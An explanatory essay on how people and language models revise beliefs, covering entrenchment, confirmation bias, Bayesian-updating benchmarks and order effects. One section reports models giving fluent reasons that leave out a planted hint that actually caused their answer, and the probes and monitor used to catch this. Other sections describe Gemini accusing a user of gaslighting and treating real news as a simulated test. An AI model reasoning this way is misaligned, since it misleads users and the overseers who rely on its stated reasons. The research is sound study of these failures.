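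The same approach works for judging sources. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes of light that Ernest Rutherford's assistants could not see. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when the experiment could not have produced any. This gave a reason to distrust them that did not depend on who was right about the physics.

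Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, thinks that scientists settle such cases by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately, and that calculations like Dorling's do not show which hypothesis they should blame. This criticism is fair for a calculation that stops at the contradiction, since its result depends on estimates that people may dispute. But the two approaches can be combined, because Bayes' rule can also use the result of a separate test.

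Suppose the model whose credence in 1932 fell to 0.76 asks the source five yes-or-no questions whose answers it can verify. If the source gets only two right, trust falls below 0.01 and the credence returns to 0.95. The excuse was correct, and the model can dismiss the denial completely. If the source gets all five right, trust rises to 0.95 and the credence falls to 0.52.

Until someone runs the test, the model should lower its credence somewhat despite the excuse. If it stays at 0.95, it is acting as if the source had already failed. The same applies to the ceremony story. The model may rate it as the most likely explanation, but it should still lower its credence in 1932 enough to reflect the chance that the story is false, and start from that lower figure when the next source arrives.

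### How people resolve contradictions

People readily come up with excuses of this kind. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) asked 62 people to explain short scenarios in which a new statement conflicted with a general rule and a fact. For example, the rule might be that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, the fact that someone is worried, and the new statement that this person has no such difficulty.

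In 83% of the explanations the researchers could classify, people changed or rejected the rule instead of the fact. A typical explanation was that people with good ways of coping can concentrate despite their worries. The researchers call revising the rule non-minimal because a general rule supports many other conclusions. They acknowledge that the standard logical theory of revising a list of beliefs does not rank giving up the rule above or below giving up the fact.

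In a second experiment, 60 people were given the explanations and told that they came from a trustworthy source. This time 86% of the revisions were non-minimal. However, all the explanations described exceptions to a rule, so the design encouraged people to change the rule.

A third experiment, also with 60 people, used several specific rules in place of each general one and measured how many statements people changed. They changed more than necessary in 67% of cases. Where one change would have been enough, they made an average of 2.1 or 2.9, depending on the type of problem.

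These experiments were designed for participants to accept the new statement, so they do not measure how often people use an explanation to dismiss evidence. They show that looking for an explanation can lead someone to revise more as well as less. Someone who decides that some worried people can concentrate has changed their mind, and this should affect what they expect of the next worried student. An explanation is more suspect if it applies only to the case it was introduced to explain.

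### Judging sources by whether they agree

In the bridge example, the model lowered its trust in the source because the source contradicted it. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this belief-based updating and distinguishes it from outcome-based updating, which compares a source's statements with results that someone later confirms. Outcomes are better evidence, but they are not always available. A jury, for example, usually has to judge a witness without learning for certain what happened.

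A simpler alternative is to assume a fixed reliability for every unknown source. *Knowledge through social networks* gives the example of assuming each is right 66% of the time. This avoids favouring sources that agree, but it treats careful and careless sources alike.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated strategies of this kind in agents that were otherwise optimal. Misjudging the quality of evidence made the agents' beliefs less accurate under some conditions and did little harm under others, and in some conditions no strategy helped. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, reports that judging sources by how well they fit one's expectations can work better than fixed guesses about their reliability if one's background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically under unfavourable conditions.

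A model can judge sources by how often they agree with it only if its own background knowledge is mostly right. Suppose an accurate source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a worthless one is right half the time, and their errors are independent of the model's. If the model is right on 90% of the questions, the accurate source will agree with it 86% of the time and the worthless one 50%, so agreement is a good guide. If the model is right on half the questions, both sources will agree with it equally often, so agreement can't distinguish them. If the model is right on only 30%, perhaps because the subject is full of popular misconceptions, the accurate source will agree with it 32% of the time and the worthless one 50%, so the model will learn to prefer the worthless source.

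If a model judges sources by how often they agree with it, sources that share its mistakes will seem more reliable than they are. The model therefore needs to check sources on some questions with confirmed answers, preferably in the subject where it is considering dismissing a source.

People also judge sources this way. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants thought a source more reliable after it made a claim they expected. Unexpected claims clearly lowered its perceived reliability in one experiment, but the result in another was inconclusive.

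Participants could also regard a source as anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than right. A denial from such a source should raise their credence in the claim it denies. This cannot happen in the bridge example, where an untrustworthy source is no worse than a coin toss.

### Checking unwelcome evidence harder

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more confident in the view they already held. Many psychologists took this as evidence of irrational updating.

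One defence is that the readers may have suspected researchers of distorting their findings. Gershman explains that a supporter with this suspicion can take the unfavourable study as further evidence of distortion, and then reasonably become more confident that the penalty works.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a different defence in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People tend to examine a study more closely when it contradicts their beliefs, and so find more flaws and alternative explanations in it. Kelly argues that this can be reasonable, because nobody has time to examine everything and scientists also spend more effort on results that conflict with what they expect. Someone who has found a real flaw in a study should also give that study less weight, even if they would not have looked for flaws in a study they liked.

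The reply is that a reader who knows the scrutiny was uneven has to allow for that. Suppose half of all studies on a question have a serious flaw. A flawed study is no better than a coin toss, a sound one is right 90% of the time, and a careful check finds 80% of the flaws and never invents one. A reader with a credence of 0.80 in some claim sees one study for it and one against it, and checks only the one against. The correct credence depends on the result of the check:

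| Result of checking the contrary study | Correct credence | Credence of a reader who gives no credit for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No flaw found | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 0.80 | 0.86 |

If the contrary study passes the check, it deserves more weight than the favourable study, which nobody has checked. A reader who gives it that weight can expect to end up at 0.80 on average, as the martingale property requires. If the reader instead treats the two studies as equal when no flaw turns up, their confidence can only rise or stay the same. They can predict a rise from 0.80 to 0.86 before they start reading, so the rise cannot come from the evidence.

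Kelly's defence therefore justifies the extra checking only for someone who is prepared to lose confidence if the contrary evidence holds up. The calculation also assumes that the check never finds a flaw that isn't there. A language model can write a fluent objection to almost any study, so its objection may be weak evidence that the study is unsound. One way to test this is to give the model the same study with the conclusion reversed and see whether it still raises the objection.

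## Rationalisation in language models

A single reply rarely shows that a model is rationalising, so researchers look for drift across many replies. They also change one thing in a question and check whether the model's stated reasons account for any change in its answer.

### Predicting an update from the prior

*Martingale Score* looks for drift. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its own updates (the martingale property), so across many questions its prior should not predict how its credence changes. The researchers test this by fitting a straight line:

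change in credence = intercept + slope × prior

The slope is the score, and a positive slope means that high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which is belief entrenchment. For example, suppose the slope is 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 does not change on average. A credence of 0.9 will then rise by 0.04 on average, and a credence of 0.1 will fall by 0.04.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 on three kinds of question:

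- Forecasting: questions from Metaculus and Polymarket about events after the models' training data ended.
- Opinions: views that people posted on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum to invite counterarguments.
- Paper review: whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

Each model reasoned step by step under three conditions: no extra prompt, a prompt to consider that it might be wrong (critical thinking), and a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, then read the reasoning and gave a probability for each step.

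The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and kind of question, and significantly so in 48. The table averages the published slopes over the six models:

| Kind of question | No extra prompt | Critical thinking | Argue for existing belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Opinions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

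These slopes are for a single step of reasoning, so small values can add up. The average slope in forecasting was 0.037. If it stayed the same for ten steps, credences of 0.70 and 0.30 would drift to about 0.79 and 0.21 without any new evidence.

Prompting models to think critically barely helped. The average score in the paper was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 without it, including a second set of tests in which two copies of a model debated. The fall in forecasting came almost entirely from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose slope dropped from 0.076 to 0.007.

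The prompt to argue for the existing belief was designed to produce the most entrenchment, and it doubled the average slope in forecasting. But it also produced all three negative slopes, which were in paper review. The paper's averages appear to ignore minus signs. With the signs included, this prompt has the lowest overall average of the three prompts (0.064).

None of debate's 18 slopes in forecasting differed significantly from zero, but in paper review its slopes averaged 0.14, well above the average for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, but one model is too few to show that the training caused the difference.

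In forecasting, steeper slopes were associated with worse Brier scores. Always forecasting a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. On the fitted line for step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly below that, and a slope of 0.04 to a score above it. The researchers did not show such a link for paper review, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

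Drift of this size should do little harm to accuracy by itself. If a well-calibrated credence of 0.70 drifts to 0.79 without new evidence, its expected Brier score worsens only from 0.210 to 0.218. The forecasts scored close to 0.25 mainly because they contained little information, and entrenchment can explain only a small part of their poor scores.

### What else could tilt the line

A positive slope can also come from an overly cautious first estimate. Suppose a model initially gives 0.70 to statements that are true 78% of the time and 0.30 to statements that are true 22% of the time. If good reasoning corrects these estimates to 0.78 and 0.22, the slope is 0.4, which looks like severe entrenchment, even though the expected Brier score improves from 0.178 to 0.172.

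This explanation fits the forecasting results poorly, because correcting a cautious initial belief would not explain why steeper slopes went with worse scores. It is harder to rule out for the opinion questions, which have no correct answers to check against. The evidence for entrenchment is therefore least certain for the opinion questions, even though their average slope was the steepest.

The researchers also found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. This does not rule out entrenchment, because they measured the absolute difference between the credence and the outcome, which can improve when a model becomes overconfident. If a model assigns a credence of 0.60 to each of a set of statements and 60% of them are true, raising every credence to 1 reduces the average difference from 0.48 to 0.40 but worsens the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40.

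Noise in the judge's estimates has the opposite effect on the slope. An estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, and an estimate that is too low by a higher one. Suppose the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. A rational model would then have a slope of about −0.14. Independent errors would therefore hide entrenchment rather than falsely suggest it. However, the judge estimated all the steps of a chain together, so its errors may have carried over between steps, which would make this effect smaller.

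A model that updates badly can still have a slope near zero. Resetting its credence to whatever the latest 80% accurate source reports gives a slope of −0.64, but this can be offset by updating too little on other questions.

The result is harder to interpret because the slope measures how the reasoning changed the judge's estimates, and the judge may have started from a different view than the model. The judge was instructed to give its own estimate as an outside observer, and it gave its first estimate before reading any of the reasoning. Such a difference in starting views might explain the negative slopes in paper review. If a model argued for accepting nearly every paper, the judge's lowest estimates would have had the most room to rise.

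GPT-4o's estimates correlated with those of other judge models at 0.75 to 0.78 and with those of two human raters at 0.72 and 0.88, though the humans rated only about 20 problems each. This is good evidence that the judges roughly agreed about each credence, but weaker evidence about changes of a few percentage points between steps, because all the judges could tend to grow more confident as an argument goes on.

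The study's main limitation for questions about contradiction is that the models received no new evidence while they reasoned. The researchers acknowledge this and leave outside evidence to future work. A model could become more extreme when it reasons alone and still overreact to a message that contradicts it, as Gemma overreacted to opposing advice in the latitude experiments.

### Beliefs that shape the reasoning

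If a model's reasoning tends to confirm its prior belief, the bias could enter when the model writes its reasons or when it draws an answer from them. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated these two stages in three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B). They had each model answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and used the probabilities it gave the options as its prior belief. They counted a belief as strong when most of the probability was on one option. The model then wrote its reasoning and answered again. The researchers used a majority vote among four stronger models to determine which option the reasoning supported.

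The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. In the first stage, when the model's beliefs were stronger, its reasoning was shorter, explained the favoured option, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others, and was more likely to support its original answer. When Mistral was confidently wrong, most of its errors came from this stage, because it wrote reasoning for the wrong option and then followed it.

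In the second stage, the relevance and conclusiveness of the reasoning clearly affected uncertain answers but had a weaker effect on confident ones.

These correlations don't by themselves show bias. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France will also give a short explanation that supports their first answer. Mistral's direct answer and its reasoning come from the same weights, so they should usually agree, especially on easy questions.

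A further test avoids this problem by giving a model another model's reasoning. Wan and colleagues chose cases where the reasoning supported a different option from the reader's own direct answer and contained enough information to answer the question. The table shows how often the reader adopted the option that the reasoning supported:

| Questions | Writer | Reader | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
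|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General common sense | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| General common sense | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

The researchers conclude that strong beliefs are hard to "debias". But, as with the adviser in the latitude experiments, an ideal observer would also switch less often when it was more confident.

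The resistance is excessive only if the strong beliefs were stronger than justified, and Mistral's probably were. It was highly confident on a large share of the common-sense questions, but its direct answers were right only 71.1% of the time. Mistral may therefore have weighed contrary reasoning correctly and still kept too many wrong answers because it started out overconfident.

Wan and colleagues also use confirmation bias to explain why reasoning helps more with some tasks than others. Reasoning raised OLMo2's accuracy on algebra problems from 24.4% to 52.8%, but lowered Mistral's accuracy on common-sense questions from 71.1% to 69.0%. A simpler explanation is that algebra takes several steps of calculation, which a model can hardly do when it answers directly.

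Their better evidence comes from questions that require background facts. Supplying the facts should reduce biased search of memory, so reasoning should help more. With the facts supplied, the gain from reasoning grew from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama, but shrank from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model can also give reasons that had little to do with its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, produced such cases by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. They attributed an option to an expert, placed it in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, or labelled it as correct in a hidden-looking tag around the question. They planted a hint for every option in turn, so most of the hints were wrong.

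They also asked each question without a hint, which let them sort the responses into three groups:

- Motivated: the model switched to the hinted option.
- Aligned: the model chose the hinted option with or without the hint.
- Resistant: the model kept a different answer.

The models were Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Planting an answer as the model's own produced the most switches, and the tag produced the fewest. This fits the latitude experiments, in which a model was less likely to choose another answer when it could see its own. However, the follow-up message in this condition asked the model to explain its reasoning, which encourages it to justify the planted answer. Models rarely switched to an option that was not hinted, so random variation probably explains few of the switches.

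The model's reasoning often didn't mention the hint, and the main tests used only those cases. If the model chose the hinted option, a reader of its reasoning could not easily tell whether it would have done so without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to detect whether the hint had changed the answer in two ways, and compared the results. They had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read the whole text and judge. They also trained a probe, a classifier that made the same prediction from the internal activity of the model that had answered.

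A probe applied just before the model started reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano given the full text. A probe applied after the reasoning did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In a harder test that also included resistant cases, the early probes scored between 65% and 82%. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would score 50%.

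The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on thousands of labelled examples from the same benchmarks, whereas GPT-5-nano only received instructions. A stronger monitor might close some of the gap.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. By definition, the hinted option in a motivated case differs from the answer the model would otherwise give. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that difference, without detecting rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause the behaviour.

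One test with Qwen gives some idea of when the hint is active. Although the text never mentioned the hint, a probe on a middle layer of the network identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. The probe's accuracy fell close to chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% near the end, just before the model answered.

Following a hint can be rational, because an expert's opinion is evidence. The fault is that the written reasons present the answer as the result of working through the question. These models mostly changed their answer to match a suggestion and then justified the new answer, rather than dismissing contrary evidence to protect a belief. Still, the results show that a model can give fluent reasons for a conclusion that has another cause, so its explanation of why it rejected a source is weak evidence that it had a good reason.

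### How far the comparison with people goes

"Motivated reasoning" is a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion one wants. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies with ten language models to test whether the manipulations used on people also work on models. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those told they would have to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party. The other studies covered subjects such as fracking, immigration and tax cuts.

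The models did not follow the human pattern. The researchers correlated average human and model responses across each study's conditions. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three were significantly positive.

These results are incomplete because in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study, the model gave too few usable answers to compare. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few in all four studies. Some resemblance could also have gone undetected, since GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.50 in the study of fracking and nanotechnology was not statistically significant.

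The models also lacked the political identities that the manipulations act on in people, so a reminder of party loyalty could hardly affect them. Pate and colleagues left these identities out on purpose, and they cite earlier work in which models behaved more like people engaged in motivated reasoning when a prompt assigned them a persona.

Their findings therefore don't conflict with those on entrenchment and planted hints. A model can drift towards its first answer because each new sentence depends on the text before it, without wanting the answer to be true. This affects the choice of remedy. Psychologists often ask people to be even-handed or to prepare to justify their opinions, but giving models similar advice did little to reduce the Martingale Score.

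### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 insisted that it was still 2024 and explained away evidence to the contrary. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, encountered this when he tried the model on 17 November, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Google released the model the next day (Fortune, 2025).

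The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes Karpathy's post on X that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". It rejected his repeated attempts to prove the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accused him of trickery and gaslighting. Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet access at first. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

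The first mistake was the prior about the current year. People start using a model after its training data end, and often keep using it for a year or more. A model whose data stop in 2024 should therefore assign most of its probability to later years, even before a user gives the date.

The accusation of trickery then made the mistake hard to correct, because trickery could explain any evidence Karpathy offered, just as a suspected bias shared by every source could explain anything those sources reported. If a model is 0.99 confident that it is 2024, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a user would forge any amount of evidence for a false date, no evidence from the user can lower its confidence below about 0.91.

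However, if a search that the user does not control returns results that are a thousand times as probable in 2025 as in 2024, the credence that the year is 2024 falls from 0.91 to about 0.01. Such a search could test Gemini's excuse, and the model gave up the excuse when it failed the test. The case is therefore less severe than one in which no evidence could change the belief. Still, the model should already have become less confident before the search.

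It was also a single conversation, described by Karpathy himself. It does not show how often Gemini 3 made this mistake, or whether a differently worded message would have changed its answer.

A language model can keep a mistaken belief about the current date even when search results contradict it. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), published by a user of Gemini 3 Pro, contains excerpts from the model's reasoning on several questions about current events. The model had search results dated 2026, and in one case its prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026. It still described the results as "almost certainly simulated" and inferred that someone was testing how it handled a fictional future. It treated the stated date as further support for this conclusion.

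A date after the end of a model's training data is poor evidence that the model is being tested, because every genuine conversation also takes place after that point. If such dates are equally common in tests and in real use, seeing one should not change how likely the model thinks a test is. News that seems strange is only slightly better evidence, since a year of real events will usually include some that the model would have thought unlikely.

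The final answers were nearly always reasonable, according to the user. For example, Gemini correctly named the head of the US Department of War after its reasoning had suggested that the news reports were satire or came from an alternate reality. An evaluation that scored only the answers would have missed this. The model seems to have answered within a scenario it did not accept as real, so a model may answer correctly after new evidence without believing that evidence.

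These excerpts come from one user, who chose them to illustrate a complaint, so they don't show how common the problem is. One reader suggested the problem might be a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to take control of a model. This is only a guess, but a model that learns to distrust strange claims in retrieved text could well distrust some true ones.

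A model can get the date wrong without rationalising the error. In January 2026, Futurism asked several chatbots whether 2027 was next year (*Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, 2026). ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered no, then corrected themselves in the same reply. Gemini 3 answered correctly. ChatGPT and Claude only had to compare two numbers in their own text, whereas Gemini in November had to decide whether to trust a person.

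## Testing updates where the correct posterior is known

A model can revise its credence in the right direction but by too much or too little. To measure this error, researchers can set every probability in a small artificial world, give the model evidence one piece at a time, and compare its credence after each piece with the one Bayes' rule gives. The latitude experiments did this with an adviser whose accuracy was stated. Psychologists have tested people in the same way since the 1960s.

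### Bags of coloured chips

The Swiss university EPFL gives an example from the work of the psychologist Ward Edwards. An experimenter picks one of two bags at random. One holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter draws a chip, shows it and puts it back. After twelve draws, eight chips have been red and four blue. Most people put the probability that this was the mostly red bag at about 0.7, but the correct answer is about 0.97.

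Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip cancels one red. That leaves four red chips, which multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. An answer of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify, so people moved a quarter of the correct distance in log-odds.

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments on conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs by less than Bayes' rule requires. The shortfall did not depend on the prior or grow with the amount of data, but it was smaller when each piece of data carried less information. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards concluded that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the change Bayes' rule requires, but by too little.

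People might misjudge how informative each chip is, or judge each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly. Asking for a credence after one chip helps to tell these errors apart, because someone who makes only the second error will get that answer right. People may also doubt that the draws are random, in which case they should update less than the experimenter calculates.

Two numbers can describe many such errors. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use a formula from the economist David Grether, which for a yes-or-no statement is:

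posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule sets both powers to 1. A β below 1 means underreaction to the evidence, a β above 1 means overreaction, and an α below 1 means neglect of the prior. The answer of 0.7 corresponds to a β of 0.25, but it gives no information about α, because the experiment started from even odds, which equal 1, and 1 to any power is 1. A test that always starts at 0.5 can therefore miss neglect of the prior completely.

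### Coins and films in BayesBench

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the bag experiments to language models. They tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in four environments:

- Coin flips: the model sees flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one.
- Film ratings: the model sees a user's ratings, works out which of four types of viewer the user is, and predicts the user's rating of another film.
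- Social judgment: the model follows a Reddit user's account of a conflict and predicts whether commenters will blame that user.
- Medical triage: the model reads a patient's messages and judges how urgent the case is.

Only the coin and film environments have exact posteriors, because the likelihood of a sentence about a quarrel or a headache is not known.

For the coin, the reference treats every bias as equally likely at the start. The correct probability of heads on the next flip is then:

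(1 + number of heads) ÷ (2 + number of flips)

Before any flips, this gives 1/2. If the first four flips are heads, heads, tails and heads, the correct probability goes to 0.67, 0.75, 0.60 and back to 0.67, since three heads in four flips give 4/6.

The models answered with a letter, such as A for heads and B for tails, and the researchers used the probability a model gave each letter as its credence in that option. A model may be more likely to choose A whatever it stands for, so the researchers asked again with the letters swapped and averaged the results. If a model gives heads 0.72 as option A and 0.62 as option B, its credence is 0.67. With five options, they rotated the options through the five positions, which takes five queries instead of the 120 needed for every possible order. Averaging removes the bias completely if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability.

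They used two measures of error. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's estimate and the reference. For example, an answer of 0.80 after three heads in four flips is off by 0.13. The total variation distance compares whole distributions by adding up the gaps for all the options and halving the sum. It is 0 if the distributions match and 1 if they do not overlap. If the correct probabilities of the four viewer types are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a model gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is 0.3.

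Over 100 coin flips, the models usually updated in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The error also depended on how many flips each message contained. Qwen 3B's average error was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten and 0.18 with all 100. Every prompt gave the running totals, so miscounting cannot easily explain these differences.

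The larger models may have given extreme answers because of the prompt rather than because they held extreme beliefs. The prompt told them to predict the next flip, and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model that knew the coin's exact bias and chose the likelier side would therefore put nearly all its probability on heads. Asking the models what percentage of flips land heads would test this explanation. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary with how they ask for a belief.

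The film ratings allow a test of whether a model uses what it has inferred. The researchers replaced titles and genres with meaningless labels, so the models had to rely on the ratings. The table gives each model's distance from the reference on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better:

| Model | Viewer type | Rating of the new film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
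| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest model in each family was the best at identifying the viewer type and the worst at giving the correct distribution of ratings. Some of this may again be because the models were asked for a single answer. The reference also had an advantage, because it was computed from the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages. Even so, some models predicted better when told which type they had judged most likely, so they had not fully used their own inference, though the gains were modest and uneven.

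The two environments without exact posteriors still allow some checks. A Reddit user's tone is not evidence of fault, so the verdict should be the same whether the user is apologetic or defensive. Tone did not significantly change the final verdicts, but models blamed users less when talking to them than when reading the same facts without a conversation. In triage, models often overestimated the severity of intermediate cases. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, models labelled 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies.

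Samanta and colleagues did not test any closed frontier models and call for others to do so. The models they tested also had to answer immediately, whereas in the coin experiments of Li and colleagues, models that wrote out their calculations came much closer to the correct weight.

### Is learning from context Bayesian?

The coin results bear on a dispute about whether language models learn from context by something like Bayes' rule. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly do, and that their errors come mainly from poor priors rather than poor updates. Samanta and colleagues reply that this agreement with Bayes' rule depends heavily on circumstances.

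More evidence can help to settle this, because the effect of a poor prior should fade. Suppose a model treats an unfamiliar coin as if it had already seen 15 heads in 20 flips, so its estimate starts at 0.75. If the next 100 flips include 25 heads, the estimate should fall to 40/120, or 0.33, not far above the correct 0.25. With a prior of this kind, the estimate always lies between the starting point and the observed frequency of heads. Larger models in BayesBench went past the observed frequency towards 0 or 1, which such a prior cannot explain. Either they updated badly or the letters misrepresented their beliefs.

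In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property to test models without needing to know the correct prior. Suppose a model has seen three heads in four flips and gives heads a probability of 0.67. If it started from a uniform prior, its credence should rise to 0.71 after another head and fall to 0.57 after a tail. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.67, the model's current credence, as the martingale property requires. If a model's average credence drifts when it continues the sequence with flips drawn from its own predictions, it is not updating by Bayes' rule, whatever its prior. But a model can pass this test without being accurate, since one that never changes its credence also passes.

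Gupta and colleagues also found that observed flips outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the stated bias is a claim that may be wrong or an assumption the model is told to make, so a test has to specify which. Li and colleagues give a reference for the first case. Suppose a source that is right 75% of the time says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and is uninformative when it is wrong. Before any flips, the correct probability of heads is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.725. If the next ten flips include six heads, trust in the source and the probability of heads should both be about 0.74. If they include only three, trust should fall to 0.03 and the probability of heads to 0.35. In the second case, where the user tells the model to assume a bias of 80%, the probability should stay at 0.8 whatever the flips show.

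### Failing to revise, revising without cause and reacting to noise

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents *BeliefTrack*, a benchmark that separates errors a single accuracy score would combine. The model lists every hypothesis that the evidence still allows, rather than giving probabilities, and a program works out the correct list after each message. One task is to discover a hidden rule about triples of numbers, and the other is to find the fault in an electrical circuit.

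Suppose there are three possible rules: the numbers ascend, their sum exceeds 10, or the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. The model learns that the triple 3, 8, 1 breaks the rule. The sum is 12, so this rules out the sum rule and leaves the other two. The researchers then test for three failures:

- Failed Stay: the model gives a wrong list after evidence that should change nothing. For instance, learning that 9, 1, 2 also breaks the rule leaves the same two candidates.
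- Failed Update: the model gives a wrong list after a correction. If 3, 8, 1 in fact follows the rule, only the sum rule remains, so the model has to restore a hypothesis it had rejected.
- Failed Isolation: the model gives the right list without irrelevant text in the conversation, but a wrong one with it.

In a pilot with 135 rule-discovery problems containing irrelevant text, GPT-5.2 made errors on 20.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus on 46.7%. The main experiments tested two smaller models:

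| Model and task | Failed Stay | Failed Update | Failed Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, circuits | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rules | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, circuits | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |

These rates overstate how often a user would see a failure, because the researchers ran each problem three times and counted it as failed if any run failed. If errors are independent and equally likely on every problem, a 47% failure rate means that about 19% of individual runs failed.

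Failed Stay also includes models that never found the correct list, not only those that found it and then abandoned it. Qwen2.5-7B failed nearly everything, possibly because it could not solve the problems. If so, its results are poor evidence about how it revises beliefs.

Failed Isolation avoids part of this problem by requiring a correct answer without the noise, but random errors can still inflate it. A model that gets 19% of runs wrong for unrelated reasons will sometimes be right on the clean version and wrong on the noisy one. This would happen at least once in three runs on about 40% of problems. Qwen3.5-9B's rates were more than twice that, so the irrelevant text probably misled it. Running the clean version twice would give a proper baseline.

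Xu and colleagues also asked models to rank all the hypotheses at each step. After a correction, restored hypotheses often stayed low in the ranking, so their absence from the model's list was more than a listing error. In other cases, a model ranked a correct hypothesis first but still left it out of its list. An evaluator who sees only the list would treat both as the same failure to update.

### The same evidence in a different order

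If the order of the evidence carries no information, a model should end with the same credence whatever the order. Cheng and colleagues tested this with trial records from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split each trial into pieces of evidence and presented them to a model in three rounds. The prosecution order put the most incriminating evidence first, and the defence order reversed this.

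All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, convicted significantly more often in the prosecution order. The effect persisted when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

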